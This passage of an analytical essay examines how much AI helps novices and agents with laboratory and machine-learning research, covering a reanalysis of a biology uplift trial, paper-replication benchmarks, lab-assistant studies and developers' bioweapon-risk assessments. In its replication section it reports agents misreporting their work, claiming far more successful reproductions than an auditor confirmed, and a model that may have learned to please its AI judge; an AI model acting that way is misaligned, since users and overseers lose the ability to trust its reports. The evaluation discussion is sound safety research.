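However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, and the coding gave them credit if the right ones were anywhere on the list. They could still have used the wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues looked up what each participant had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

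| People in the AI group | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Under the original coding, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on step. Under the new coding, 12 of 29 (41%) did. Of the 65 people in the AI group who did not succeed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong materials or the wrong method, and 17 had the right materials and method but still failed. The original coding had put 44 people in that last category.

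Some of those 17 may have come close, because passing required making two separate products, both essentially free of errors. In Hong and colleagues' figures, 22 people in the AI group made at least one product with few or no errors. If all 22 were among the 29 with a workable plan, about three-quarters of the 29 managed the manual work at least once. The true share may be lower, since some people may have got one product right and used the wrong materials for the other.

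The notebooks record what participants used, but only the conversations can show whether a model suggested it. A participant who chose wrongly might instead have misread a good answer, followed a web page or guessed. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already reported frequent errors on this task. The models were therefore probably responsible for many of the 31 wrong choices, though not necessarily all.

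### What correct advice could have achieved

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the hands-on success rate "could be as high as 41%", and they acknowledge that people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway. For the whole group, 41% is probably too high. Choosing well took careful reasoning, so the 29 who chose well were probably more able, on average, than the 31 who did not, and careful people are likely to do better at the bench too. Participants who scored higher on the trial's reasoning test, for example, did better at cell culture. To find out how typical novices do with a correct plan, researchers would have to give one to a random sample of them.

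Counting only the last attempt may also raise the figure. Suppose a participant started with the right plan, failed because of poor technique and then switched to a wrong plan. The recoding counts this person as someone who chose badly, although poor technique caused the first failure. Novices could easily make this switch, because a failed sample often doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 12 successes among 29 people is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

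By a rough calculation, if all 31 people had used the right materials and method and then succeeded as often as the other 29, about 13 more would have passed, and the AI group's success rate at DNA assembly would have been 32% instead of 16%. If they had succeeded half as often as the other 29, the rate would have been about 24%.

The effect on the trial's main result would have been smaller, because the core sequence also included virus production. Fourteen people in the AI group completed that task, and four of them also completed DNA assembly. Even if correct advice had got the other ten through DNA assembly, 14 of 77 people (18%) would have completed the core sequence. If the number completing it had doubled, the rate would have been about 10%, and a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference between that and the internet group's 6.6%. Wrong advice may have held people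 back in virus production too, but these counts cover one decision in one task.

### The missing half of the comparison

The counts also cover only the AI group. They help explain why so many people with AI failed at DNA assembly, but not why they did no better than people without it. Explaining that would also require knowing how often the internet group chose badly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 12 people in the AI group (16%) and 14 in the internet group (18%) succeeded at this task.

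Hong and colleagues had found that the AI group made its first requests sooner, but that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. This comparison used the coding that turned out to be too generous, so it is now hard to interpret. The same problem affects one of the trial's more encouraging findings, that the AI group led at every step of DNA assembly except the last. One of those steps was requesting the correct materials, and people who order more things are more likely to include the right ones.

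The internet group also kept notebooks, so researchers could recode its choices in the same way. If its members chose badly about as often as the AI users, the decision was hard for novices and AI guided them no worse than the web did. If they chose badly less often, AI misled some people who would have done better with a search engine. If they chose badly more often, AI improved people's plans, but something in the lab work cancelled the advantage.

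Even without this recoding, the AI group had its largest lead at cell culture, which requires careful technique and visual judgement, and did slightly worse than the internet group at DNA assembly, which starts with a problem on a screen. These results don't fit the idea that AI can help with everything except manual skill. Chance could explain part of the pattern, but the conversations suggest another reason. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, whereas DNA assembly required the models to analyse the specific files that the organisers had supplied.

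Cell culture is a standard procedure described in many documents, so a model can recall it or look it up. But no document lists what to choose from one particular laboratory's stock. The model had to work that out from the files, and in 2025 it often got it wrong. Search alone could not supply the answer, but the missing knowledge was not tacit in the usual sense, because the information that distinguished a right choice from a wrong one was all in writing.

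### How participants used the models

METR points out that a trial like this measures what the model can do together with how well the participants can use it. Many people may be slow to learn how to get good help from a model, and others may need months to build tools that make a new model easier to use. If so, the trial would underestimate what more practised novices could achieve with the same models.

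People in the AI group ran fewer web searches than the internet group and used AI more than any single website, so for many of them it must have been the main source of written advice. But some hardly used it, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, or roughly a million words.

Up to 40% of the participants using AI never uploaded an image, though Hong and colleagues could count uploads only to ChatGPT and Gemini. These participants apparently described everything in words, including what they saw under the microscope. A photograph can show a detail that a novice wouldn't think to mention. However, people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% interval 0.59 to 1.52). People who were struggling may have had more reason to upload images, just as they may have had more reason to use AI heavily.

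The AI group lost faith in AI during the trial, as one would expect if people kept following advice that failed. They may even have been becoming better judges of the models. But distrusting AI in general doesn't help anyone identify which answer is wrong, and a participant who doubted every recommendation still had to choose materials.

A medical experiment shows how people can fail to benefit from a capable model even when the task requires no manual skill. Members of the public read scenarios written by doctors and decided what to do (University of Oxford, 2026). Those with AI made no better decisions than those who used online searches or their own judgement. Yet the models correctly identified the conditions about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the scenarios directly.

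The Oxford researchers found that users often didn't know what information the model needed, and that its replies mixed good and poor recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. The models were older than most of those in the Active Site trial, and a single medical decision is very different from eight weeks in a laboratory. But the Oxford task involved no hands-on work, so a gap between a model's test scores and what people achieve with it is not, by itself, evidence that they lacked manual skill.

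### Is failing to spot bad advice a lack of expertise?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers and still say that the novices failed because they lacked expertise. A trained biologist would probably have noticed that the advice was bad, or would have asked a better question in the first place. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise an incorrect answer or to know what to ask next, and that this may be why AI seems to help trained researchers more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that unskilled users can't check instructions leads to the same conclusion.

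In 2025, wrong advice and missing expertise often contributed to the same failure, because the model made a mistake that the user couldn't catch. Blaming some of the 31 wrong choices on the model and the rest on the novice would be misleading.

But better models would make up for one kind of missing expertise more than the other. Somebody has to do the manual work however good the advice is, unless a machine takes it over, but the ability to catch a model's mistakes matters less as the model makes fewer of them. If novices failed mainly because they couldn't recognise bad advice, a better model could remove much of the obstacle without teaching them anything.

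Rodriguez and colleagues found some evidence that this is happening. The 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written prompts much better. Hong and colleagues also mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors in this kind of analysis.

The improvement with poor prompts may matter as much as the corrected mistakes. Novices write poor prompts and miss errors for much the same reason: they don't know which details are important. In the original trial, a participant might have needed some expertise to get the right answer out of a model capable of giving it. A model that gives good advice when asked a vague question reduces that need.

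Even so, the evidence that a repeat of the study could find more uplift is about the quality of the advice, not what novices would do with it. Seventeen people in the AI group had a workable plan for DNA assembly and still failed. Another 17 never requested materials, and it is unclear whether better answers would have got them started.

Nelly Mak, who co-wrote the reanalysis, also co-wrote the article in which Jia and colleagues argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Her views don't cast much doubt on the counts, which follow a clear rule. But the choice of task also calls for some caution, because one would most expect to find bad advice instead of bad technique in a decision made entirely at a computer. A similar study of cell culture, which is mostly manual work, might find a quite different split between the two.

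Newer models still struggle with harder laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. (It is a different test from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) In each task, an AI agent receives the records that scientists had when they were deciding what to do next, and must make its own decision. Graders compare that decision with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria per task. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

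The models' ordinary laboratory advice is not necessarily wrong 59% of the time, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any tasks that an AI solved too easily, and a laboratory's actual decision may not have been the only sensible one. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a novice would seldom know that one was needed.

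## AI agents in ordinary laboratory work

The agents in LabBench only had to decide what a laboratory should do next. In ordinary research, scientists also use agents to run whole experiments on a computer, guide people at the bench, and improve laboratory methods. An agent may replace a skill, teach it or bypass it, and the people working with the agent often still supply much of the skill.

### Reproducing a paper on a computer

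Machine learning is a good field for studying unwritten know-how because a typical experiment is a computer program. An agent can read a published paper, write the program, run it and compare its results with the paper's. No one handles physical samples, so poor manual skill can't explain a failure. Instead, the paper may have left something out, the agent may have used poor judgement, or the published result may have been unreliable.

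In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference. The agents could search the web but could not look at the papers' original code. The researchers worked with each paper's authors to break the papers down into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, weighted by importance. A score of 30% therefore means that an agent met about 30% of the requirements by weight, not that it replicated 30% of the papers.

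The best agent in the main 2025 experiment scored 21.0%. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested its own system, AiScientist, alongside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a score for another system in November.

| System | Date | PaperBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 21.0% |
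| Codex with GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 29.5% |
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | April 2026 | 33.7% |
| CLEAR | November 2026 | 29.9% |

Chen and colleagues used a newer AI model to grade the attempts, so the rise since 2025 is only approximate. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5, and they might score well above 34%. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between papers. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on one paper and 1.5% on another.

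A low score does not necessarily mean that the paper lacked essential information. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, PhDs in machine learning, and allowed them to use AI assistants. The participants' best attempts at three of the papers averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. Some of the shortfall must reflect the amount of work involved.

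PaperBench makes papers look more complete than they are in one respect. It gave every agent and every human participant a list of clarifications from the original authors, covering details the papers left out. Collins's laser builders got this kind of help by telephone. The scores therefore measure what agents can do with a paper and some of the relational knowledge missing from it.

Even so, writing the program was easier than making it work. o1 scored 43.4% when graders checked only whether it had written suitable code, and 24.4% in a similar set-up where the code also had to run and produce the right results. Something like the gap between planning an experiment and getting it to work exists even when the task involves no manual work.

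Part of that gap seems to come from poor organisation. The agents in AiScientist keep their plans, results and failed attempts in shared files, so an agent that takes over a task can see what others have tried. Without those files, the system's score fell by 6.4 points. Liu and colleagues also blame the papers, writing that "research artifacts are not executable specifications". CLEAR first turns the paper into an explicit list of what to build, which a person can check before the agents write any code. It scored slightly lower than AiScientist but cost about a third less per paper.

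### With the authors' code and without it

Comparing papers that come with code and papers that don't also helps show how much the text leaves out. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference and sorted them by what the authors had released. For each paper, they chose one important result in advance for the agents to reproduce within a set tolerance. Each of four agents tried every paper once.

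| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 33 | 15% |

The drop suggests that code contains know-how that the papers do not. But an agent without the code also has more work to do, and papers released without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons.

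More surprisingly, the best agent failed on 20 of the 34 papers for which everything was available. The most common mistake across all the papers, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write a program for the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents also gave up early, using on average only 29% of the available computing time in failed attempts. The Glasgow scientists who measured sapphire similarly had to learn patience from their Russian colleague.

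The agents also often misjudged their own work. They claimed success in 128 runs, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 successes, and the auditor confirmed 10. A user who could not check the results would often have believed that a failed reproduction had worked.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the success rates don't measure what the best available AI can do. They also had no human attempts for comparison. They mention an earlier human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code, but the papers and the standard of success were different. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance, and the researchers could not tell whether the cause was a mistake by the agent, chance or different hardware.

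A smaller study had much better results. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave agents only the paper and its accompanying materials. According to a summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agents matched all 158 targets in 12 runs on four papers. The software required agents to record evidence for each claim before finishing, which may have prevented the early stopping that Salunkhe and colleagues saw. Four papers are too few to show that most papers contain enough information to be replicated. The targets drawn from the same paper also differed between runs, as did how closely the results matched its numbers.

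### Where the missing details come from

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to this problem. It calls a missing detail relational if an agent can recover it from the code of papers that the target paper cites, somatic if the agent has to find it by running its own program, and collective if the agent has to compare many similar projects to learn what researchers in the field usually do.

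Running a program requires no manual or visual skill, so "somatic" is only an analogy here. Still, the scheme separates details that an agent can look up from those it has to discover by trial and error. Li and colleagues built a system that does both. On 40 test papers, the performance of its programs differed from that of the papers' original code by about 10% on average.

However, their definition of tacit knowledge covers only details that an agent can recover given enough related code and trial runs. Their success therefore shows that agents can fill many gaps, but it can't show that agents can fill all of them.

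Asking the author is sometimes the easiest way to fill a gap. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before publication. The agent had each paper's code and a checklist in which its authors explained what the code was meant to reproduce. The checks were unsuccessful for 85 of the tables and figures, but 68 of those gave no good reason to ask for changes, for example because an experiment would take too long to run in full or its data were private.

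Human reviewers approved 20 queries to the authors and closed all of them after the authors replied or revised their material. Some results still had not been fully reproduced. Much of what the authors added was relational knowledge that fits in a sentence or two, such as whether a script repeats an experiment or only redraws a table from saved results. Without that information, an agent's failed check would have been easy to misread.

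Other skills seem to improve more with practice than with advice, even in an AI system. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) hid a results figure in each of many papers and gave agents an hour to reproduce it. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, by having it attempt many of these tasks and rewarding its better attempts. Faraday directs GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Faraday was tested on tasks from scientific fields it had not practised on, and 60% of the time it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone.

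The researchers then tried to get the same improvement from written instructions. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions, using records of earlier attempts and comments from the AI judge that scored them. The final version identified specific mistakes GPT-5.5 had been making but hardly improved the scores.

This looks a lot like tacit skill, since practice helped but a written account of the mistakes did not. However, Faraday had trained with the same AI judge that later scored it, so it may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 comparisons, though the researchers had chosen cases where the judge had already scored it well ahead.

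When one of these agents succeeds, the person who wanted the paper reproduced doesn't need programming skill. But the paper's text supplies only some of the know-how the agent needs. The agent gets the rest from its training, other people's code, clarifications by the authors, or trial and error. Trial and error is easier on a computer, where a faulty program often fails within seconds, than at the bench, where an attempt uses up materials and may take days.

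### Guiding researchers at the bench

*CRISPR-GPT for agentic automation of gene-editing experiments* (Qu, Huang et al., 2025) describes an assistant for planning and analysing gene-editing experiments. It takes beginners through the decisions in order, asks for missing information, drafts a protocol and helps to interpret the results. It can search the web and retrieve guidelines that experts wrote for it, published protocols and research papers. The developers also trained one of its models on discussions from an open forum for scientists, a good source of relational knowledge that papers omit.

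Junior researchers unfamiliar with gene editing tested the system in two laboratory experiments. They switched off four genes in human lung cancer cells in one and activated two genes in human skin cancer cells in the other. Both experiments succeeded on the first attempt, and tests of the cells and their proteins supported the results.

The junior researchers did better than most participants in the Active Site trial, but the people and conditions were very different. These researchers lacked experience of gene editing, but unlike the trial's novices, they had probably already learned to handle cells and liquids. They also worked with a team that included gene-editing specialists, so they had suitable equipment and probably someone to ask. The two experiments show that the system's advice was good enough for people like these to follow. To measure what the advice added, researchers would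 need to give the same task to similar people with ordinary protocols and no AI.

The result is best described as text replacing specialist planning knowledge, and it does not show that text can replace manual skill. A single successful attempt also cannot show that the assistant sped up anyone's learning.

It is also unclear how much of the success was due to retrieval. In a separate test, three human experts rated the options for one planning decision in 50 biological systems, and CRISPR-GPT's choices matched their ratings more closely than those of older general-purpose models did. Adding a literature search improved its choices only moderately. Much of its advantage may have come from instructions experts had written for it. If so, the system was largely passing on specialist knowledge that most users of an ordinary chatbot would not have.

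CRISPR-GPT relies on users to report what happens at the bench. An assistant with a camera could detect mistakes that the user did not recognise, and could in principle teach somatic skill by correcting each attempt. People at Los Alamos found the camera version of ChatGPT distracting, but it was an early system tried without a comparison group, so their experience is a poor guide to newer systems.

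Olvera writes that AI can give real-time video feedback on laboratory work, but the essay's examples are of automated equipment, not people learning a technique. A camera system that can find a tube on a bench may not be able to detect that someone is handling it too roughly. Since participants in the Active Site trial found YouTube so helpful, a fair test would compare live feedback with a good recorded demonstration. The feedback would have taught people the technique only if they still did better after it was removed. If they succeeded only while receiving it, the system would be replacing some of their judgement.

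### Improving a laboratory method

Most AI laboratory assistants help people follow an existing method. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports an attempt to have GPT-5 improve one. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 work on a routine technique for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy them. They chose a harmless experiment in which success was easy to count and each round took one or two days.

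In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the joining step. Scientists carried them out, compared them with the standard method and uploaded the data. The best results went into the instructions for the next round. Over five rounds, the scientists tested 44 variations. They also tested 13 changes to the step that gets the DNA into the bacteria, all proposed in a single round.

The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard one from the same amount of DNA. The change to the joining step gave a 2.6-fold improvement. The new joining step used two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had combined this way in a laboratory method. A much simpler change to how scientists prepared the bacteria improved the other step 36-fold.

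The simple change is more interesting for the debate about tacit knowledge. Biologists generally avoid that kind of handling because they consider the cells too fragile, but these cells tolerated it well. Caution learned from experience can be right in general and still lead people to miss a useful step in a particular case. GPT-5, which has no hands-on experience, proposed a change that many experts might have rejected. OpenAI notes that other scientists had already reported a similar idea, applied at an earlier stage, so the change was not entirely new.

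The scientists measured each variation only once in the initial tests. The best of many single measurements is probably partly due to luck, and when they retested the top eight variations of the joining step, many did less well. But they repeated the final experiments independently three times, and the improvement held up. The improvement is therefore convincing for this set-up, though its exact size is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to match the simplicity of the standard one for most purposes.

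GPT-5 proposed changes without human scientific guidance, apart from clarifying questions. People chose the problem, designed the cycle of proposals and tests, did all the practical work, and postponed proposals that needed supplies the laboratory didn't have. OpenAI did not ask a group of scientists to improve the same method without GPT-5, so the study shows what the model contributed but doesn't measure uplift.

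Here AI replaced some of the judgement needed to choose experiments. GPT-5 could propose a batch of experiments, and only one of them had to work. Agents in LabBench rarely chose the right next experiment, but choosing the one right experiment takes better judgement. A laboratory that can make only one attempt would need that better judgement.

### A robot that follows written instructions

In the same project, Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that accepts a protocol in ordinary English. A language model turns the instructions into actions, a camera system locates the equipment, and planning software computes safe movements. The developers then optimised the robot for variants of this one technique.

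OpenAI compared the robot with people on both the standard method and an improved version from GPT-5's first round. The improved version did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people carried it out, and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. The researchers could therefore use the robot to learn which method was better, and by roughly how much.

However, the robot got only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did with the same methods. OpenAI thinks it needs more precise liquid handling, better temperature control, and some of the "nuances of manual cell handling". Comparing the two methods doesn't reveal this weakness, because the robot did worse with both. The weakness matters little if a scientist only wants to know which method is better, but more if they need many colonies.

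This is the clearest attempt in these studies to bypass manual skill, because a person who could write the protocol would not have to perform the steps. But engineers had to build some of that skill into the robot, much as manufacturers did with PCR. In Olvera's account, automated laboratories work well because specialists have tuned them for particular projects, and experts must calibrate them again for every new workflow. Because the robot can follow instructions in ordinary English, nobody has to program each movement, but experts may still have to do that calibration.

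Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer. They imagined robots guided by AI that had learned from thousands of rounds of experiments. OpenAI's trial was far smaller and covered two versions of one technique. To show that a robot bypasses skill more generally, researchers would have to give it an unfamiliar protocol and record how much help it needed before the protocol worked.

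### Skilled hands and unpublished failures

The bench studies gave AI unusually good conditions. In OpenAI's experiment, competent scientists tested each proposal, so a poor result usually meant that the proposal was poor. If novices had done the work, a poor result could have come from their mistakes or from GPT-5's, and the model could have abandoned a good idea because it was carried out badly. The participants in the Active Site trial had this problem.

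The short rounds also helped. Five rounds of one or two days each take five to ten days. If each round took a month, the same amount of learning would take five months, even with an AI that reads the literature in minutes, because AI can't make cells grow faster. The laboratory would also have to keep its equipment and conditions stable throughout.

Published successes are also a biased sample. A laboratory whose junior researchers failed with an AI assistant has little reason to write a paper about it, and a company has even less reason to publicise a failed trial of its own product. Qu and colleagues, like OpenAI, reported on systems they had developed. Their results can be accurate and still give too favourable a picture of what usually happens.

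Tests on machine-learning papers are more informative in this respect because the researchers usually report failures. Salunkhe and colleagues' agents failed in 327 of 400 runs. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a larger event, in which 1,221 people used coding agents over 19 days to check papers from a 2026 conference. Automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers examined, but only 266 papers (12%) were fully reproducible in these attempts. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, a disagreement that a single laboratory's report of success cannot reveal.

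## What the evidence asks of uplift assessments

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge how much it would help someone who wanted to make a weapon. No published bench trial has used 2026 models, so this judgement depends mostly on written tests, planning exercises and expert opinion. Developers explain their judgements in system cards, and Anthropic also publishes risk reports that each cover all its models. Developers have to take a position on tacit knowledge, even if they don't use the term, because information is less dangerous when people lack the skill to use it.

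### How developers treat missing skill

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use an existing type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the novel-weapons threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new types. A well-resourced team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

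In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether the model passes the known-weapons threshold, and applies the matching safeguards anyway. In 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent's biological and chemical capability as "High" without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A developer that takes this approach can apply safeguards without settling whether novices could manage the laboratory work.

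Anthropic firmly concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the novel-weapons threshold. Its reasons are that the model rarely has new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement, is badly calibrated on technical questions, and makes mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Although Anthropic describes weapons work as "skill-intensive", these reasons concern the model's judgement rather than people's manual skill. The next model may not have these weaknesses, but people would still need the manual skill. An assessment that finds low risk should therefore state whether that finding depends on the model's weaknesses or on the need for manual skill.

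Brent and McKelvey warned that safety assessments based on tacit knowledge could create "a false sense of security". Their warning doesn't apply very well to the Mythos 5.1 decision, which would depend on the model's errors. It is harder to say whether it applies to the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model. In that card, Anthropic calls the uplift "limited" for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, and is uncertain how much the model might speed up people with expertise. The uplift could be limited by the users' missing skills, the model's limitations, or both.

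Developers also treat tacit knowledge as something to test. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, has suggested that AI could supply knowledge that is otherwise tacit and hard to get. It argues that a quiz is not enough to assess this and that evaluations should "involve real people". People took part in testing Mythos 5.1, but they wrote and judged plans, and none of the evaluations listed in the model's card involved hands-on laboratory work.

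### Ratings called uplift

Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant advice that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0.

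These ratings measure the quality of advice, not uplift, because there was no group without AI. The chemists' scores also show how much the ratings could depend on whom a company asks.

Participants' own impressions have the same limitation. In the crop-protection exercise that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They had only 16 hours, so they may have been right, but they were guessing, because nobody had tested a group without the model. Such impressions can also change, as participants' views of AI's value did over a few weeks in the Active Site trial.

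An outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not cross the novel-weapons threshold. It mainly objects that the decision "inordinately depends" on the subjective views of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. It also objects that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although the company gave outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks.

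The reviewers want more experts, independent checks and new automated tests. They point out that evaluations based on expert judgement may become too slow as models improve. Automated tests are faster, but they cannot measure what a person could do in a laboratory. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that high-scoring designs would work biologically.

### What a threshold leaves out

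Anthropic changed its novel-weapons threshold in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the test used to be whether a model could "significantly help" and is now whether it can replace scarce expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering it alone.

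The worry seems justified. A model could halve the time a competent team needs without ever replacing a world-leading specialist. The threshold covers text that replaces a skill, but it may not cover text that helps people learn the skill faster.

Anthropic's own statements show that a model can stay below its novel-weapons threshold and still provide significant uplift. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* described Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of the same model, as potentially giving a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. A reader who learns only that a model is below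 the threshold could easily underestimate how much Anthropic thinks it could help such a user.

### From single steps to a finished task

Most assessments measure performance on separate tasks, but the harm at issue would require someone to complete a long series of them. If a project has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

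| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 50% on all five | 3% |
| 90% on one, 50% on the other four | 6% |
| 60% on all five | 8% |

Raising the success rate of one step from 50% to 90% does less for the final result than a small improvement on every step. Even if AI made that one step certain to succeed, the chance of finishing would only double. In general, making a step certain divides the chance of finishing by the step's original success rate. AI can therefore add very little at a step that people already pass 90% of the time, however well the model scores on it.

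Retries change these figures a great deal. If people can attempt each step up to three times and can tell when an attempt has failed, a 50% chance of success per attempt gives them an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing each step and about a 51% chance of finishing all five. If AI raises the chance per attempt to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 72%.

The risk ratio is then only 1.4, compared with 2.5 when each step allows a single attempt, but the difference is 21 percentage points instead of less than five. If people could retry forever, everyone would finish eventually, and AI would affect only the time and materials they used. On average, they would need ten attempts in total with a 50% chance of success at each step and just over eight with a 60% chance. Partly for this reason, the same model can look much more or less helpful depending on how long a trial lasts, and trials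 should record attempts and time as well as completion.

Retries help less when failures have a common cause. If 40% of people started with a wrong plan and never revised it, they would fail however often they tried, and the 51% completion rate in the example would fall to about 31%. Some participants in the Active Site trial had this problem because they had the wrong materials, which good technique could not make up for.

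Success on one step is also correlated with success on the others, because people differ in ability. If half of a group passes each step 90% of the time and the other half passes 10% of the time, the average success rate on each step is 50%. About 30% of the group would finish all five steps, nearly all of them from the abler half. Multiplying the average success rates would give only 3%, about a tenth of the true rate.

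If AI helps only the weaker half, raising their chance of success on each step from 10% to 30%, the average chance per step rises from 50% to 60%, as in the last row of the table, but the share of people who finish barely changes. If AI instead helps only the stronger half, raising their chance from 90% to 100%, the average rises by just five points, but the share who finish rises from 30% to 50%.

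The numbers are invented, and real steps are less uniform, but the example shows why an assessor cannot calculate end-to-end uplift from average scores alone. The assessor also needs to know whether the same people passed the different steps, how many attempts they had, and which failures ruined later work.

The label "end-to-end" can also mislead. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 end-to-end scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above its benchmark of 0.80. The tasks test whether the model can design a whole process on a computer, so the scores don't measure the chance that a person would complete it in a laboratory.

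### Trials and release dates

Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, discusses its lessons in an essay published by METR. He argues that written tests can no longer help rule out risk because models now outscore experts on most of them, so assessors need evidence from people doing the practical work.

Such evidence arrives too late to inform a model's release. A company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the participants' part of the Active Site trial alone took eight weeks. Four new leading models came out during the trial. Developers sometimes skip even the less demanding studies. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that are not at the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

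Righetti therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, that would not delay individual releases. Developers would still run computer-based tests on every model, and the trials would check how well those tests predicted what people could do. If evidence were needed constantly, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models appeared.

The plan depends on being able to correct mistakes. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) people have already downloaded. Righetti acknowledges this limit, and says the plan would also fail if the danger between trials were intolerably high. For an open-weight model, a trial would be most useful before release, or on an earlier model with similar abilities.

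The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a written test on each new model, but he argues that this advantage has shrunk because models now pass most such tests within months. He thinks the larger obstacle is finding people who can run a trial well, since this one took four people more than a year.

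Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. However, a trial would have to be about three times as large to reliably detect a doubling of a low success rate. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so a trial that size need not cost three times as much, though it would need more laboratory space and supervision. Organisers could also combine results from successive trials if they kept the tasks the same, but the combined figure would reflect a mixture of older and newer models.

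Adding another model to the AI group costs little once the participants have been recruited. It shows what people can do with the best tools available, which is a sensible thing for a government to ask. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model adds, which would require a separate group of participants.

### Safeguards before results

Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Filters that detect dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a bad result would have to delay its model or release it with hastily built safeguards. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to adjust them so that they block fewer harmless scientific questions.

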